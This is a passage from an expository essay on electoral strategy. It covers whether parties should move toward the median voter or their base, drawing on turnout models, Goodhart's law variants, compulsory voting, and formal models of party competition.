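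These ideas apply to a party's base only by analogy, as no established theory of elections is named after Goodhart. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a related complaint about the Democrats in *The Median Voter Theorem is a Clarity Trap* (Programmable Mutter). He writes that moderates expect left-wing voters to back the nearest party "even if they think that you are a centrist sellout". He thinks a party that trusts fixed metrics may miss changes in the voters behind them, though he accepts that moving to the centre often wins votes. Steven Taylor largely agrees with Farrell in his reply, *A Return to the Median Voter* (Outside the Beltway), and points out that these voters could stay home or choose a third party. But Taylor also believes that most people vote by party identity rather than policy, which is a reason to expect the base to stay.

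### How much loyalty can a party afford to lose?

In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 eligible voters, two parties each have a base of 400, of whom 90% turn out. The other 200 are swing voters who all vote and split evenly, so each party gets 460 votes. One party then moves to the centre and wins the swing voters by 60% to 40%, or 120 votes to 80. If its base still turns out at 90%, it wins by 480 to 440. If turnout in its base falls to 80%, it loses 40 votes and the parties tie at 440.

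In general, if the base has *b* voters and the party wins a share *p* of *s* swing voters, the move adds *s*(2*p* − 1) to its margin. The party breaks even if base turnout falls by *s*(2*p* − 1)/*b*. In this example, that is 200 × 0.2 ÷ 400, or 10 points. With 400 swing voters and bases of 300, the break-even fall is nearly 27 points.

The rival's base matters too. Its members also see less difference between the parties after the move, and some of them may stay home.

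| Turnout in the party's own base | Margin if the rival's base stays at 90% | Margin if the rival's base falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +40 | +60 |
| 85% | +20 | +40 |
| 80% | 0 | +20 |
| 75% | −20 | 0 |

A base voter who leaves for a third party reduces the party's margin over its rival by one vote, the same as one who stays home. A voter who switches to the rival reduces it by two, so losing 20 voters to the rival, 5% of the base, would also cancel the gain.

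A 10-point fall in base turnout would require a large rise in alienation. Oprea, Martin and Brennan (2024), in *Moving toward the Median*, collect several estimates of how alienation affects turnout. In Zipp's study of American presidential elections from 1968 to 1980, people who were one standard deviation more alienated were between 1.5 and 4.5 points less likely to vote. In Plane and Gershtenson's study of Senate races from 1988 to 1992, the difference was 6 points. Even using the Senate figure, the average base voter would have to become about 1.7 standard deviations more alienated for turnout to fall by 10 points, even though base voters near the centre will like the new platform better than the old one.

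These estimates favour the centrist side, but they compare people who were close to a party with other people who were far from it. They do not measure how people respond when a party they were close to moves away from them.

### Four ways in which the forecast can go wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways that relying on a proxy for a goal can break the link between the two. The party's goal is its margin after the move, and its proxy is the loyalty it measured beforehand.

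Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that loyalty among the groups in a party's base averages 85%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the polls measuring it have an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A group that polls at 95% is probably very loyal, but the poll probably overstates its loyalty. Its expected loyalty is 85 + 10 × 16/(16 + 9), or 91.4%. A party that takes the groups with the highest polled loyalty for granted will therefore get somewhat less loyalty than it expects, even if no voters change their minds.

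Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the harm done by error in a proxy depends on how the error is distributed. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, choosing ever higher values of the proxy still improves the goal. In another case they analyse, the error is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, so choosing the highest values of the proxy mostly selects errors, and the goal falls to its minimum. A party that compares dozens of platforms and adopts the one with the best forecast risks something similar if a few of the forecasts leave out a mass walkout by the base.

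Extremal Goodhart occurs when a party moves beyond the range in which it measured the relationship between its position and its vote margin. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and each votes for the nearer party if it is within 0.4 of her and otherwise abstains. The rival stands at 0.6. When the party moves from 0.3 to 0.4, everyone still votes, and the party goes from losing by 10 points to a tie. A strategist who extends the trend expects another 10 points from moving to 0.5. But at 0.5 the party loses everyone to the left of 0.1, a tenth of the electorate, and ties again at 45% each. The strategist could not have seen this limit in the earlier results, because the party had not yet moved far enough to lose those voters.

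A party can lose loyal voters by moving even if its data about them is accurate. Suppose it knows for certain that 90% of its base votes for it at 0.3. If they do so because it is at 0.3, moving to 0.5 removes the reason for their loyalty. This is an example of causal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate with a plan to build windmills where the wind is strong. Enough windmills would slow the wind. How much this matters for a party depends on why its voters are loyal. A voter whose family has always supported the party, or who detests the rival, will probably accept a new tax policy. A voter who chose the party for its old tax policy may not, though both look equally loyal in the voting records.

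Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. The rival party gains when disappointed base voters stay home, so it may spend money telling them that their party has betrayed them, or quietly help a third party they might like. Supporters can also respond to what the party measures. Manheim and Garrabrant recall a story that the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Similarly, if a party gives concessions to whoever seems likely to leave, more of its supporters have a reason to tell pollsters that they might. The party will then think its base is less loyal than it is, and may stay further from the centre than it needs to.

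### Voters with nowhere else to go

The economist Albert Hirschman examined the position of such voters in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm or organisation can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to try voice first. But an organisation listens to complaints partly because the people making them could leave, so unlimited loyalty weakens a member's voice.

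Hirschman used these ideas against Hotelling's conclusion that a party could ignore the voters at its own end of the line. He agreed that a voter on the far left gains nothing by switching to the party of the right. But because she has no useful exit, she has the strongest reason to use voice, and she may work much harder than a centrist to influence the party from inside. Hirschman's example was the Republicans' choice of the conservative Barry Goldwater as their presidential candidate in 1964. Goldwater lost in a landslide, so the example also shows that voters without an exit can move a party in a direction that makes it lose the election.

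The political scientist Paul Frymer gives a less hopeful account in *Uneasy Alliances* (1999). He calls a group electorally captured when it votes overwhelmingly for one party, the other party doesn't seriously compete for its votes, and its own party can therefore take it for granted. His main case is African Americans, who mostly supported the Republicans in the decades after the Civil War and have mostly supported the Democrats since the 1960s. Frymer argues that in both periods party leaders feared losing white swing voters if they championed black interests, so they gave those interests less attention than the group's loyalty might have earned. He also applies the idea to gay and lesbian voters in the Democratic Party and to the Christian right in the Republican Party.

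Loyal voting is not enough to show that a party has captured a group, because a group may vote heavily for a party that serves it well. A captured group is one that would get more if both parties competed for its votes. Capture depends as much on the rival party's behaviour as on the group's. A party that measured a group's loyalty while no rival was seeking its votes knows little about how the group will respond if the rival makes an offer.

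### Is a threat to stay home credible?

Suppose a base voter is at 0.1, her party is at 0.3 and the rival party is at 0.7. Her party is considering a move to 0.5, and she and voters like her want to warn it that they will stay home if it moves. But after the move, her party would be 0.4 from her and the rival 0.6. If her group's votes decide the election, the group does better by voting for the party than by letting the rival win. The party can work this out beforehand and ignore the warning. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, because the group would gain if the party believed the threat but would lose by carrying it out.

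Some voters really would feel unable to support a party 0.4 away from them, so their threat to withhold support is believable without any strategy. Leaders of a group such as a trade union or a church network can make its threat more believable by announcing publicly what would make them withdraw their endorsement, since nobody would take them seriously next time if they backed down. Voters can also sit out one election in protest to press the party to change before the next. Hirschman described the boycott as a similar mixture of exit and voice, in which customers leave but promise to return if the firm changes.

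Whether a boycott is worthwhile depends on how the party responds. If the boycott lets the rival win, the voter at 0.1 has a government 0.6 away from her for one term instead of 0.4. If the party then goes back to 0.3, she gains 0.2 for every term in which it governs from there instead of from 0.5. If there is only a one-in-four chance that it goes back, she needs more than four such terms for her expected gain to exceed her loss, even if she cares about later terms as much as the next one.

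A sensible base will sometimes want its party to move. With the rival at 0.6 and everyone voting, the party loses at 0.3, ties at 0.4 and wins anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If a voter at 0 could choose the platform, she would put it just to the right of 0.4, because at 0.3 she would get the rival's policy. She and a party that only wants to win therefore agree on moving just past 0.4 but disagree about going further, since each further step makes the party's victory safer and its policy worse for her.

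"Lesser evil" voting means backing the nearer party however disappointing it is. John Halle and Noam Chomsky defended it in a 2016 brief for the American left. They argued that people should judge a vote by its consequences, not as self-expression, so left-wing voters in close states should support the less harmful candidate. They accepted voting for a third party in safe states. A protest vote there makes some sense as a threat to the nearer party, since it shows up in the results without helping the rival win.

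Abstention is also a poor way to send a message, because the party can see that a vote is missing but not why. It may decide that the group is unreliable and try even harder to win swing voters.

Opponents of lesser-evil voting argue that if a party learns a group will always vote for the nearer party, it can move away from that group without losing its votes, until its platform is next to its rival's. The group also depends more on its party when the two parties are further apart. Oprea and colleagues describe research by Graham and Svolik, who found in experiments that voters punish undemocratic behaviour less when politics is more polarised. Voters who reject their own party's candidate have to accept the other party's policies, which is a greater sacrifice when those policies are further from their own.

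The two sides disagree most about whether a party that loses votes at its own end of the spectrum will move back to regain them. A group of loyal voters has a reason to abstain now and then only if it thinks its party will probably move back. For one person acting alone, neither the case for abstaining nor the case for voting has much force, because a single vote hardly ever decides who wins.

High turnout among a party's base may result from the party not having moved, so it doesn't show that the party can move safely. If the party stays at 0.3 for fear of losing its base, 90% of the base turns out, the same share as if the base would vote for the party anywhere. Oprea and colleagues make the same point about extreme voters, who should turn out in large numbers when parties take extreme positions to keep them. They cite Muñoz and Meguid's study of the 2012 and 2017 French elections, in which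 polarisation raised turnout among voters who found themselves closer to one of the more extreme candidates.

### What if the law makes everyone vote?

Oprea and colleagues consider what would happen if the law removed this threat by requiring people to vote. Twenty-seven countries have some form of compulsory voting. In research they cite, it raises turnout by 7 to 10 percentage points where states do not enforce the law and by 14.5 to 18.5 points where they do. An alienated voter who has to vote will usually choose the nearer party, so neither party gains by moving away from the centre to get her to the polls. Both can then seek votes in the middle, and Oprea and colleagues expect the platforms to move closer together.

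Oprea and colleagues support this with two older models. In Callander and Wilson's model, voters stay home if no party is within a certain distance of their views, and a third party may enter. If both main parties stood at the median, a newcomer could win the alienated voters on one side, so the main parties stay apart. If voters accept a greater distance, turnout rises, and once turnout passes about 35% the parties start to move closer together. Oprea and colleagues treat a fine for not voting as an increase in the distance voters accept. In Adams and Merrill's model, voters also lean towards a party for reasons other than policy. The parties stay apart only if alienated supporters can abstain, and with full turnout both move to the median.

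Oprea and colleagues then used Callander and Wilson's model to estimate how far platforms would converge. They assumed that compulsory voting adds 16.5 points to turnout and subtracted the extra spoiled ballots that earlier studies had found.

| Net rise in turnout after spoiled ballots | Fall in the gap between platforms, from 40% turnout | From 50% turnout | From 60% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
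| 10 points | 51% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 points | 42% | 59% | 93% |
| 4 points | 22% | 32% | 58% |

These are very large effects for fairly small changes in turnout, and they depend on one model of why people abstain. In Wolf and Meir's model, turnout can rise without any change in the platforms if the new voters had been ignoring the parties' positions. There is little evidence from real countries. Singh found that mainstream parties in countries with compulsory voting moderate their messages on several issues, more so where enforcement is stricter. He also found some evidence that smaller parties may become more extreme to attract the most alienated voters. Oprea and colleagues say that nobody has yet directly tested whether compulsory voting narrows the gap between party platforms. They expect it to do so mainly where one party must win a plurality or a majority, as in the United States, and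 less under proportional representation.

People who vote only because they must may also be less likely to choose the party closest to their views. Dassonneville and colleagues found that the most reluctant voters were on average 10% less likely to do so, although the difference was statistically significant in only half of the elections they studied. Such a difference would weaken the pull towards the median but not remove it.

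Compulsory voting makes the forecast of +40 safer for a party deciding whether to move. The party's unhappy supporters can still spoil their ballots or vote for a third party, but they can no longer stay home. The base therefore loses most of its power to bargain.

### Loyalty that changes over time

Party loyalty usually changes slowly. Kollman and Platt, in *Dynamic Partisanship*, call it sticky because people tend to vote like their parents and keep their leanings. Voting may also strengthen party loyalty. Callander and Carbajal (2022), in *Cause and Effect in Political Polarization*, model voters who shift their views towards the party they have just voted for. They base this on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinions, which a voter can relieve by changing those opinions.

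If this is right, a party may keep more of its base by moving gradually. Suppose a voter at 0.05 stays home when her party is more than 0.4 away, and her views shift a fifth of the way towards the party each time she votes for it. If the party jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, it is 0.45 from her and loses her vote. If it goes to 0.4 first, it is 0.35 away, so she votes for it and her views shift to 0.12. It can then move to 0.5 at the next election and keep her vote, because it is only 0.38 from her.

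In Callander and Carbajal's model, however, the parties move the other way. Voters between the parties shift outwards each time they vote, which leaves fewer votes to win in the middle, so the parties' platforms move further apart over time. This fits the history of American politicians, who polarised earlier and more sharply than the public. Lockwood, Le and Rockey (2024), in *Dynamic electoral competition with voter loss-aversion and imperfect recall*, object that the model cannot explain why the parties in Congress grew closer for about fifty years after the 1880s. They also note that voters in the model change their preferred policies, whereas surveys show little polarisation in Americans' policy views over recent decades.

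Their own explanation starts from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Lockwood and Rockey (2020), in *Negative Voters?*, had already studied a single election with such voters. Each voter compares the parties' platforms with the platform on which the governing party won the last election, and gives a deterioration λ times the weight of an equal improvement, where λ is greater than 1. In this model, platforms often stay the same despite small changes in what the parties want, and loss aversion usually narrows the gap between them.

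The model also implies that incumbents respond less than challengers when voters' views shift. Lockwood and Rockey tested this on elections to the US House from 1980 to 2012. They measured shifts in opinion by changes in each district's presidential vote, and candidates' positions by who donated to them. Incumbent parties did adjust significantly less, though Lockwood and Rockey accept that other explanations are possible.

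Nobody abstains in this model, but loss aversion might affect a base voter's decision to turn out. Suppose λ is 2 for the voter at 0.1, whose party governs from 0.3 while the rival stands at 0.7. If her party moves to 0.5, it will be 0.2 further from her, which she feels as a loss of 0.4. The rival would be 0.4 further away than current policy, a loss of 0.8. Loss aversion doubles both her loss from her own party's move and the difference she sees between the parties, each from 0.2 to 0.4. It therefore makes a governing party's move riskier if its supporters abstain from alienation, but safer if they abstain from indifference.

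A party in opposition faces a different reaction. If the rival has been governing from 0.7, a platform of 0.5 would bring policy 0.2 closer to the same voter, so she has no loss to resent. If alienation keeps voters at home, a party should find it easier to hold on to its base while moving towards the centre after a defeat than after a victory.

In the 2024 model, Lockwood and colleagues let this comparison change from one election to the next. The voter judges new platforms against an imperfect memory of the last winning one, so she gets used to a change even though her preferred policy stays the same. Once her party has won and governed from 0.5, she no longer counts 0.5 as a loss, although it is still 0.4 away from the policy she prefers. Her resentment of the move is therefore greatest at the first election after it.

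## Why might a party that seeks only votes or seats appeal to its base?

A party that moves to the centre risks some of its supporters staying home. In several models, a party with no policy goals of its own does better by moving toward its base instead.

A more distinctive platform raises turnout among a party's own supporters, but it also alarms the rival's supporters and raises their turnout. In Wolf and Meir's costly-voting model, the second effect cancels the first, and parties that care only about their margin end up at the median. Anyone who recommends appealing to the base therefore has to explain why a party's own side would react more strongly than the other side.

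### Messages that only one side hears

*Strategic Extremism* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro, 2005) argues that a party may appeal to its base because people hear more from the party they support than from its rival. They go to its rallies, receive its letters and belong to churches or unions that work with it. During the 2004 Republican convention, for example, the Bush campaign held a closed rally for Christian conservatives, where a senator set out a far more conservative social agenda than the televised speeches did.

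In this model, each party wants the largest possible margin. A voter votes for the nearer party if the difference between her squared distances from the two parties exceeds her cost of voting. These costs are uniformly distributed across voters. Only some voters see the platform a party has chosen, and the rest rely on what they expected it to be.

When the right-wing party moves further right, informed voters on the right become more likely to vote for it and those on the left to vote against it. Both effects depend in the same way on the voter's squared distance from the platform, so the party's best platform is the average position of the people who will hear about that platform.

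Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, so the average position is 0.75 among those on the right and 0.25 among those on the left. If 90% of the right and 10% of the left hear the right-wing party's message, its audience has an average position of 0.70, and the party should stand there. If 60% and 40% hear it, the best platform is 0.55. If both sides hear it equally, it is 0.5. In general, if a share *h* of its own side and a share *l* of the other side hear the message, the platform's distance from the centre is

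(*h* − *l*) / (*h* + *l*) × the average voter's distance from the centre.

The argument fails if news of an extreme promise quickly reaches everyone, because *h* and *l* are then equal. It also weakens as more people vote whatever the parties offer, since an extreme message can then bring out fewer extra supporters. Even if all supporters already vote, an extreme message may still help the party by persuading them to donate.

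Glaeser and colleagues conclude, however, that in equilibrium each party would be better off without its private audience. Voters who do not hear the private message still guess that it is more extreme than the public one, so the party cannot credibly promise moderation while it can make a different promise in private. If it had no such audience, voters would believe that it was in the centre.

Glaeser and colleagues tested the model on religion. A very small church has too few members to matter, and a church that nearly everyone attends has members much like the electorate, so a medium-sized church should move a party furthest from the centre. If members are one and a half times as likely as other people to hear the right-wing party's message, and the church includes everyone to the right of some point, then by their formula a church of 10% of voters moves the party 0.02 from the centre,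 one of 45% moves it 0.05, and one of 90% moves it less than 0.02.

In surveys of about 112,000 people around the world between 1981 and 1997, the link between religious belief and being on the political right was strongest in countries where about 45% of people attended services at least monthly. It was weak in Norway and Russia, where few people attended, and in the Philippines, where 90% did. Chile, Brazil, Venezuela and the Dominican Republic did not fit this pattern, perhaps because of their history of left-wing clergy. In the United States, monthly churchgoers were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to vote Republican. The gap was over 20 points in Washington and Oregon but under 5 in the more religious Carolinas.

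Turnout also moved in the expected direction. Between the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, it rose by 6.7 points in non-battleground states where most people attended church monthly, and by 4.7 points in the other non-battleground states.

The best evidence for the model is that the link is strongest at middling attendance, which other theories do not obviously predict. But this evidence concerns how religious people vote, and does not show that an extreme platform won an election. *The Political Economy of Beliefs* objects that the model explains why religion matters in politics but not why Republicans and Democrats divide over it as they do. Campbell (2020) argues instead that Republican politicians stressed abortion and gay rights to win white religious voters away from the Democrats. If so, the strategy worked partly by persuading the rival's voters, each of whom changes the margin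 by two votes by switching parties.

Glaeser and colleagues also reasoned that if politicians take extreme positions for electoral reasons, their words should be more extreme than their actions. Between 1970 and 2000, there were 313 abortions per 1,000 live births in years with a Democratic president and 294 in years with a Republican one, a statistically insignificant difference, although the parties' platforms on abortion had moved far apart. The platforms sounded alike on taxes, but taxes averaged about 11% of GDP under Democratic presidents and 10% under Republican ones, a significant difference. Glaeser and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary because a president has limited control over either figure.

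### Why a party's own supporters can matter most

A party may also have reason to appeal to its base when everyone hears the same message. Adams, Merrill and Grofman, in *A Unified Theory of Party Competition* (2005), start from the fact that many voters favour a party for reasons other than its current policies, such as family habit or its past record. In the simplified version that Adams, Brunell and colleagues (2010), in *Why candidate divergence should be expected to be just as great*, use, voter *i* gets this utility from the Democratic candidate:

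*U*ᵢ(*D*) = −*a*(*x*ᵢ − *D*)² + *b* *p*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the voter's position, *D* is the candidate's, and *a* is the weight she gives to policy. The term *p*ᵢ is 1 if she identifies as a Democrat and 0 otherwise, so *b* is a bonus for her own party's candidate. The random term *ε*ᵢ covers everything else. Her utility from the Republican has the same form.

She votes for the candidate who gives her more utility, provided that it exceeds a threshold, which also has a random part. Otherwise she stays home from alienation. Let *V* be her utility from a candidate without the random term, and *A* the fixed part of the threshold. Her chance of voting Democratic is then

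e^*V*(*D*) / (e^*V*(*D*) + e^*V*(*R*) + e^*A*).

Adams and colleagues use a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right), with the average Democrat at 3 and the average Republican at 5. They set *a* at 0.25 and *b* at 2, in line with estimates from American elections, and *A* at 2, so that about half the electorate abstains. If both candidates stand at 4, a Democrat at 3 has a 41% chance of voting for her party's candidate, a 6% chance of voting for the other candidate and a 53% chance of abstaining.

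If the Democratic candidate now moves from 4 to 3.28, the candidate's expected margin rises by about 6 points among Democrats at 3 and falls by about 3 points among Republicans at 5. The Democrats respond more because many were undecided about whether to vote, and in this kind of model a person's chance of voting for a candidate changes most easily when it is near 50%. The Republicans had only a 6% chance of voting Democratic, so the candidate had little support among them to lose.

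When voters care only slightly about policy, the best platform is again an average of their positions, but weighted by how easily each voter's decision changes. With the values above, a Democrat has about three times as much weight as a Republican in the Democratic candidate's best platform.

In an electorate with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and no independents, the candidates settle at 3.28 and 4.72, on either side of the median at 4. If a third of voters are independents, they settle closer together, at 3.43 and 4.57. By the same formula, a Democrat who moved to the median while the Republican stayed at 4.72 would lose by only about 1.4% of eligible voters, or roughly 3 points among people who voted.

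The candidates in these models are also furthest apart in close races, contrary to the common belief that such races require more moderation. In a close race, each candidate has a large base to mobilise. If 80% of voters are Democrats, the candidates settle at 3.08 and 4.07, which is closer together than in the evenly split electorate, because the Republican has few supporters to mobilise and has to appeal to Democrats.

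The result needs both the partisan bonus and abstention from alienation. Without the bonus, a candidate cannot infer from a voter's party how easily she will change her mind, and both candidates go to the centre. Adams and colleagues point out that their theory does not predict divergence between two parties if everyone votes. A Democrat with an 88% chance of voting for her party would then have a 12% chance of voting Republican, so both candidates would have equal reason to court her. If people abstain only because the candidates are too alike, Adams and colleagues again expect convergence, and Wolf and Meir later proved this for their own model.

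How much this pull matters therefore depends on how many supporters stay home when their party is too far from them. Adams, Dow and Merrill, in *The Political Consequences of Alienation-Based and Indifference-Based Voter Abstention*, found that alienation and indifference each kept significant numbers of Americans at home in the presidential elections from 1980 to 1988. Weisberg and Grofman's figures for 1976 were much smaller. Glaeser and colleagues also report that in American surveys, turnout rises steadily towards both ends of the political spectrum. This is a reason to doubt that alienation is strong, because if it were, turnout should peak near the parties' platforms and fall beyond them, unless voters think the parties themselves stand at the extremes.

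In the study of five presidential elections that Wolf and Meir cite, Adams and colleagues found that both candidates stood to gain by diverging, and that their best platforms were further apart when Democratic and Republican voters were further apart. When they also allowed for voters who discount promises because they doubt a president could deliver them in full, the best platforms moved further out, but still not as far as the positions of the candidates' own partisans.

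Voters saw the real candidates as further apart than these best platforms. According to the model, American candidates could have won more votes by moderating somewhat, but not by moving all the way to the median. The search for votes explains only part of the distance between them, so something else, such as their own policy goals, must account for the rest.

### When a majority is out of reach

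A party that contests many seats may care about how many it wins, as well as whether it wins a majority. A few rebels can defeat a government that has a small majority. A losing party with many seats can obstruct the government, and its leader may keep their job. *The Race to the Base* (Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir, 2018) studies two parties that want a majority but also value each seat they win, whether or not they get one.

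In their model, each party chooses one national platform for all districts. The further left a district is, the more its voters lean towards the left-wing party, whatever platform that party chooses. Voters everywhere also share a view of which party is more competent or honest, a quality called valence. One party starts with an advantage in valence, but the campaign may widen, narrow or reverse it, and the parties must choose their platforms before they know which will happen.

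Suppose the left-wing party is behind and both parties stand at 0.5. With fairly strong party loyalty (a value of 6 in the model's formula), a very bad campaign could leave the left-wing party with 25% of the seats. The closest contests would then be in left-leaning districts, where voters like a left-wing platform, so moving to 0.4 would raise its share to 26.7%. But if the campaign instead made the parties equally popular, the same move would cut its share from 50% to 48.75% and give its rival a majority. The move therefore reduces the party's chance of winning but limits its losses if the campaign goes very badly.

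The table gives the equilibrium platforms for one set of parameter values, in which a majority is worth as much to a party as about 8% of all the seats, and a minority party values an extra seat 20% more than a majority party does. The left-wing party is the weaker one.

| Weaker party's chance of a majority if both stood at 0.5 | Weaker party's platform | Stronger party's platform |
|---|---|---|
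| 47% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 42% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 37% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.44 |

While the race is close, both parties stay in the centre to compete for a majority. When the weaker party's chance of winning falls below about 45%, it starts moving towards its base. The stronger party does not follow at first, because it might still lose and would then need its own safe seats. Once the weaker party's chance falls below about 36%, the stronger party follows to win over the weaker party's moderate supporters. Having similar platforms also leads voters to choose on competence, where the stronger party has the advantage. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the parties are therefore furthest apart when one has a medium-sized advantage.

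Bernhardt and colleagues apply this to Britain. Theresa May's Conservatives began the 2017 campaign far ahead. She made only a third of her campaign visits to seats her party held, and adopted a cap on energy prices that Labour had proposed two years earlier. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, made 52% of his visits to seats Labour already held, most of them very safe, and ran on a radical manifesto. Labour lost but gained seats, and the Conservatives lost their majority. Tony Blair's move to the centre before Labour's 1997 landslide also fits, since Labour was then a strong party. But Corbyn had been on the left of his party for decades, so his manifesto might have been just as radical if he had expected to win.

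The weaker party's retreat from the centre depends on how much the parties value seats for their own sake. If they care only about winning a majority, both stay at the median however unequal they are. If a majority is worth as much as a third of all the seats, with the other values unchanged, the weaker party stays in the centre until its chance falls to about 18%. A party that can do little without a majority in a two-party legislature has less reason to retreat than one that gains influence with each seat.

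Stronger party loyalty has opposite effects in the two models. In Adams and colleagues' model, it draws a candidate towards the base, because loyal supporters may still stay home. In Bernhardt and colleagues' model everyone votes, so stronger loyalty makes the base safer and lets a weaker party stay nearer the centre. A poll showing that supporters strongly prefer their party could therefore be a reason to move towards the base or to stay near the centre, depending on whether those supporters are certain to vote.

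### Leaving no room for a newcomer

Parties may also stay apart to protect themselves from new rivals. The economist Thomas Palfrey modelled this in 1984. In his model, two established parties choose platforms, and a newcomer then picks the position that wins it the most votes. Everyone votes for the nearest party.

If voters are evenly spread, the established parties settle at 0.25 and 0.75. The newcomer can then win about 25% of the vote by standing just outside either party or anywhere between them. If the left party moved in to 0.3, the newcomer would do best just to its left, winning 30% and leaving the left party with 22.5%. If the left party moved out to 0.2, the newcomer would do best between the parties, winning 27.5% and taking votes in the middle that the left party could have won. Vote-seeking parties choose the same platforms in Wolf and Meir's model, but in this one nobody abstains.

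Palfrey's newcomer runs even though it will lose. If newcomers ran only when they could win, the established parties would hardly need to separate. With parties at 0.49 and 0.51, a newcomer just to the right of them would take 49% of the vote and lose to the left party, which would have 50%. A wide gap between the parties therefore depends on newcomers who will run for votes even when they can't win, perhaps to promote a cause or build support for later elections.

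A newcomer has more to gain when some voters stay home, as in the model by Callander and Wilson (2007) that Oprea and colleagues used to study compulsory voting. Suppose people vote only if a party is within 0.2 of them, and both main parties stand at 0.5. Only people between 0.3 and 0.7 vote, and each party gets 20% of the electorate. A newcomer at 0.2 would win with 35%, because many people on the left had no party close enough to vote for. If the main parties stand at 0.3 and 0.7 instead, each gets 40%. The most a newcomer can get is 25%, by standing at 0.2, and the party at 0.7 still wins with 40%.

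In Callander's 2005 model, two parties each choose a national platform while independent candidates may enter in individual districts, so a party also has to worry about the districts where its platform suits voters least.

In all of these models, people vote for the party they like best even if it cannot win. Where voters fear wasting their votes, or the law makes it hard for a new party to get on the ballot, a newcomer poses less of a threat and the main parties can move closer together. The threat is hard to measure from election results, because no newcomer appears if the main parties stay far enough apart to keep one out.

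### Rewarding core groups or swing groups

A party can also appeal to voters with benefits such as grants, jobs, tax breaks or new roads. It can give these to its core groups, which already support it, or to swing groups, without changing its position on other issues.

In *Balanced-Budget Redistribution as the Outcome of Political Competition* (1987), Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull made the case for targeting swing groups. In their model everyone votes, and each person weighs the benefits the parties offer her against her existing party preference. A benefit changes her vote only if she was close to indifferent. Parties therefore spend most on groups with many such voters and little on groups with firm loyalties.

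Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins had reached a different answer a year earlier in *Electoral Politics as a Redistributive Game*. They argued that politicians know their core groups well and can predict their responses better than those of swing groups, so a cautious politician will spend on the core and accept a smaller but more certain gain.

Whether caution makes sense depends on how far behind the party is. Suppose benefits for a core group would certainly add 40 votes to the party's margin, while the same benefits for a swing group would have an even chance of adding 100 or losing 10. The swing group is worth slightly more on average, at 45 votes. If the party is 30 votes behind, it should choose the core group because that guarantees a win. If it is 60 behind, only the swing group gives it a chance of winning. A party that cares only about winning should take more risks when it is well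 behind, whereas a party in Bernhardt and colleagues' model becomes more cautious because it also values the seats it can save.

In *Swing Voters, Core Voters, and Distributive Politics* (2009), Cox noted that this debate had mostly dealt with persuasion, which means changing which party people prefer. Parties also need to mobilise their supporters to vote and to limit the number of candidates who compete for the same voters, which Cox calls coordination. Both needs strengthen the case for directing benefits to core groups. A benefit that persuades hardly anyone in a loyal group may still bring many of its members out to vote, or dissuade its leaders from backing a rival candidate.

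The two-for-one rule applies to both platforms and benefits, but an appeal to the base may also provoke the rival's supporters into voting. If the same effort would either win *s* voters from the rival or bring out *m* supporters and *n* opponents, mobilisation adds more to the margin if

*m* − *n* > 2*s*.

For example, a party might be able to use the same effort either to win 30 swing voters from its rival or to bring out 80 supporters. Winning the swing voters would add 60 to its margin, because each switch also takes a vote from the rival. Bringing out the supporters would add more only if it provoked fewer than 20 opponents into voting. A public promise on a divisive issue may provoke many opponents, while a phone call or a lift to the polling station provokes hardly any, so a party can often mobilise its base without moving its platform towards it.

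The number of supporters who would otherwise not vote limits how much a party can gain by mobilising its base. If 90% of a base of 1,000 already vote, bringing out the rest would add 100 to the party's margin, the same as winning over 50 of its rival's voters. If only 60% vote, bringing out the other 400 would add as much as winning over 200 of the rival's voters. A party that expects low turnout in its base therefore has more to gain from mobilising it, provided that something the party can offer would bring those people out.

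## Why might parties that care about policy or power stay apart?

Adams and colleagues found that American presidential candidates stood further apart than the search for votes could explain. The candidates may have wanted different policies. The economist Donald Wittman argued in 1977 that parties seek office partly to carry out policies they favor, so a party weighs its chance of winning against the policy it would carry out if it won. *Candidate Motivation* (Wittman 1983) combined this with the older view that candidates value winning for its own sake. The political scientist Randall Calvert developed the idea further in 1985, and theorists now call it the Wittman–Calvert model.

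Parties that care about policy still end up at the median voter's position if both know where it is, because they have to win to carry out their policies. Suppose the median voter is at 0 on a left-right line, and the parties' ideal policies are −1 and 1. If the left party stands at −0.3 and the right party at 0.2, the right party wins because it is closer to 0. The left party would do better at −0.1, because it would then win with a policy much closer to its ideal than 0.2. Each party can keep moving closer to 0 than the other until both are there.

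Parties stay apart when they have policy goals and are also unsure where the median voter is. If they only want office and share the same information, uncertainty does not separate them, because both move to the middle of the range where she might be.

### How uncertainty keeps the parties apart

Rodríguez and Zambrano (2021), in *Monotone Comparative Statics in the Calvert-Wittman Model*, set out the model as follows. The left party, L, stands at *x*_L and the right party, R, at *x*_R. Voters choose the nearer party, so L wins if the median voter turns out to be to the left of the midpoint between them. Let *P* be the probability of that, and *u*(*x*) the value L puts on policy *x*. L chooses its platform to make this as large as possible:

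*P* × *u*(*x*_L) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(*x*_R)

Moving towards R makes L more likely to win, but winning is then worth less to L. In equilibrium, each party's platform lies between its ideal policy and its rival's platform.

Suppose the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between −*a* and *a*, and each party's loss equals the distance between the policy and its ideal. If L loses the election, policy is 1 + *x*_R away from its ideal. If it wins, it saves the gap between the platforms. L therefore wants the largest possible value of *P* times the gap, which works out as

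[(*x*_R + *a*)² − (*x*_L + *a*)²] / 4*a*.

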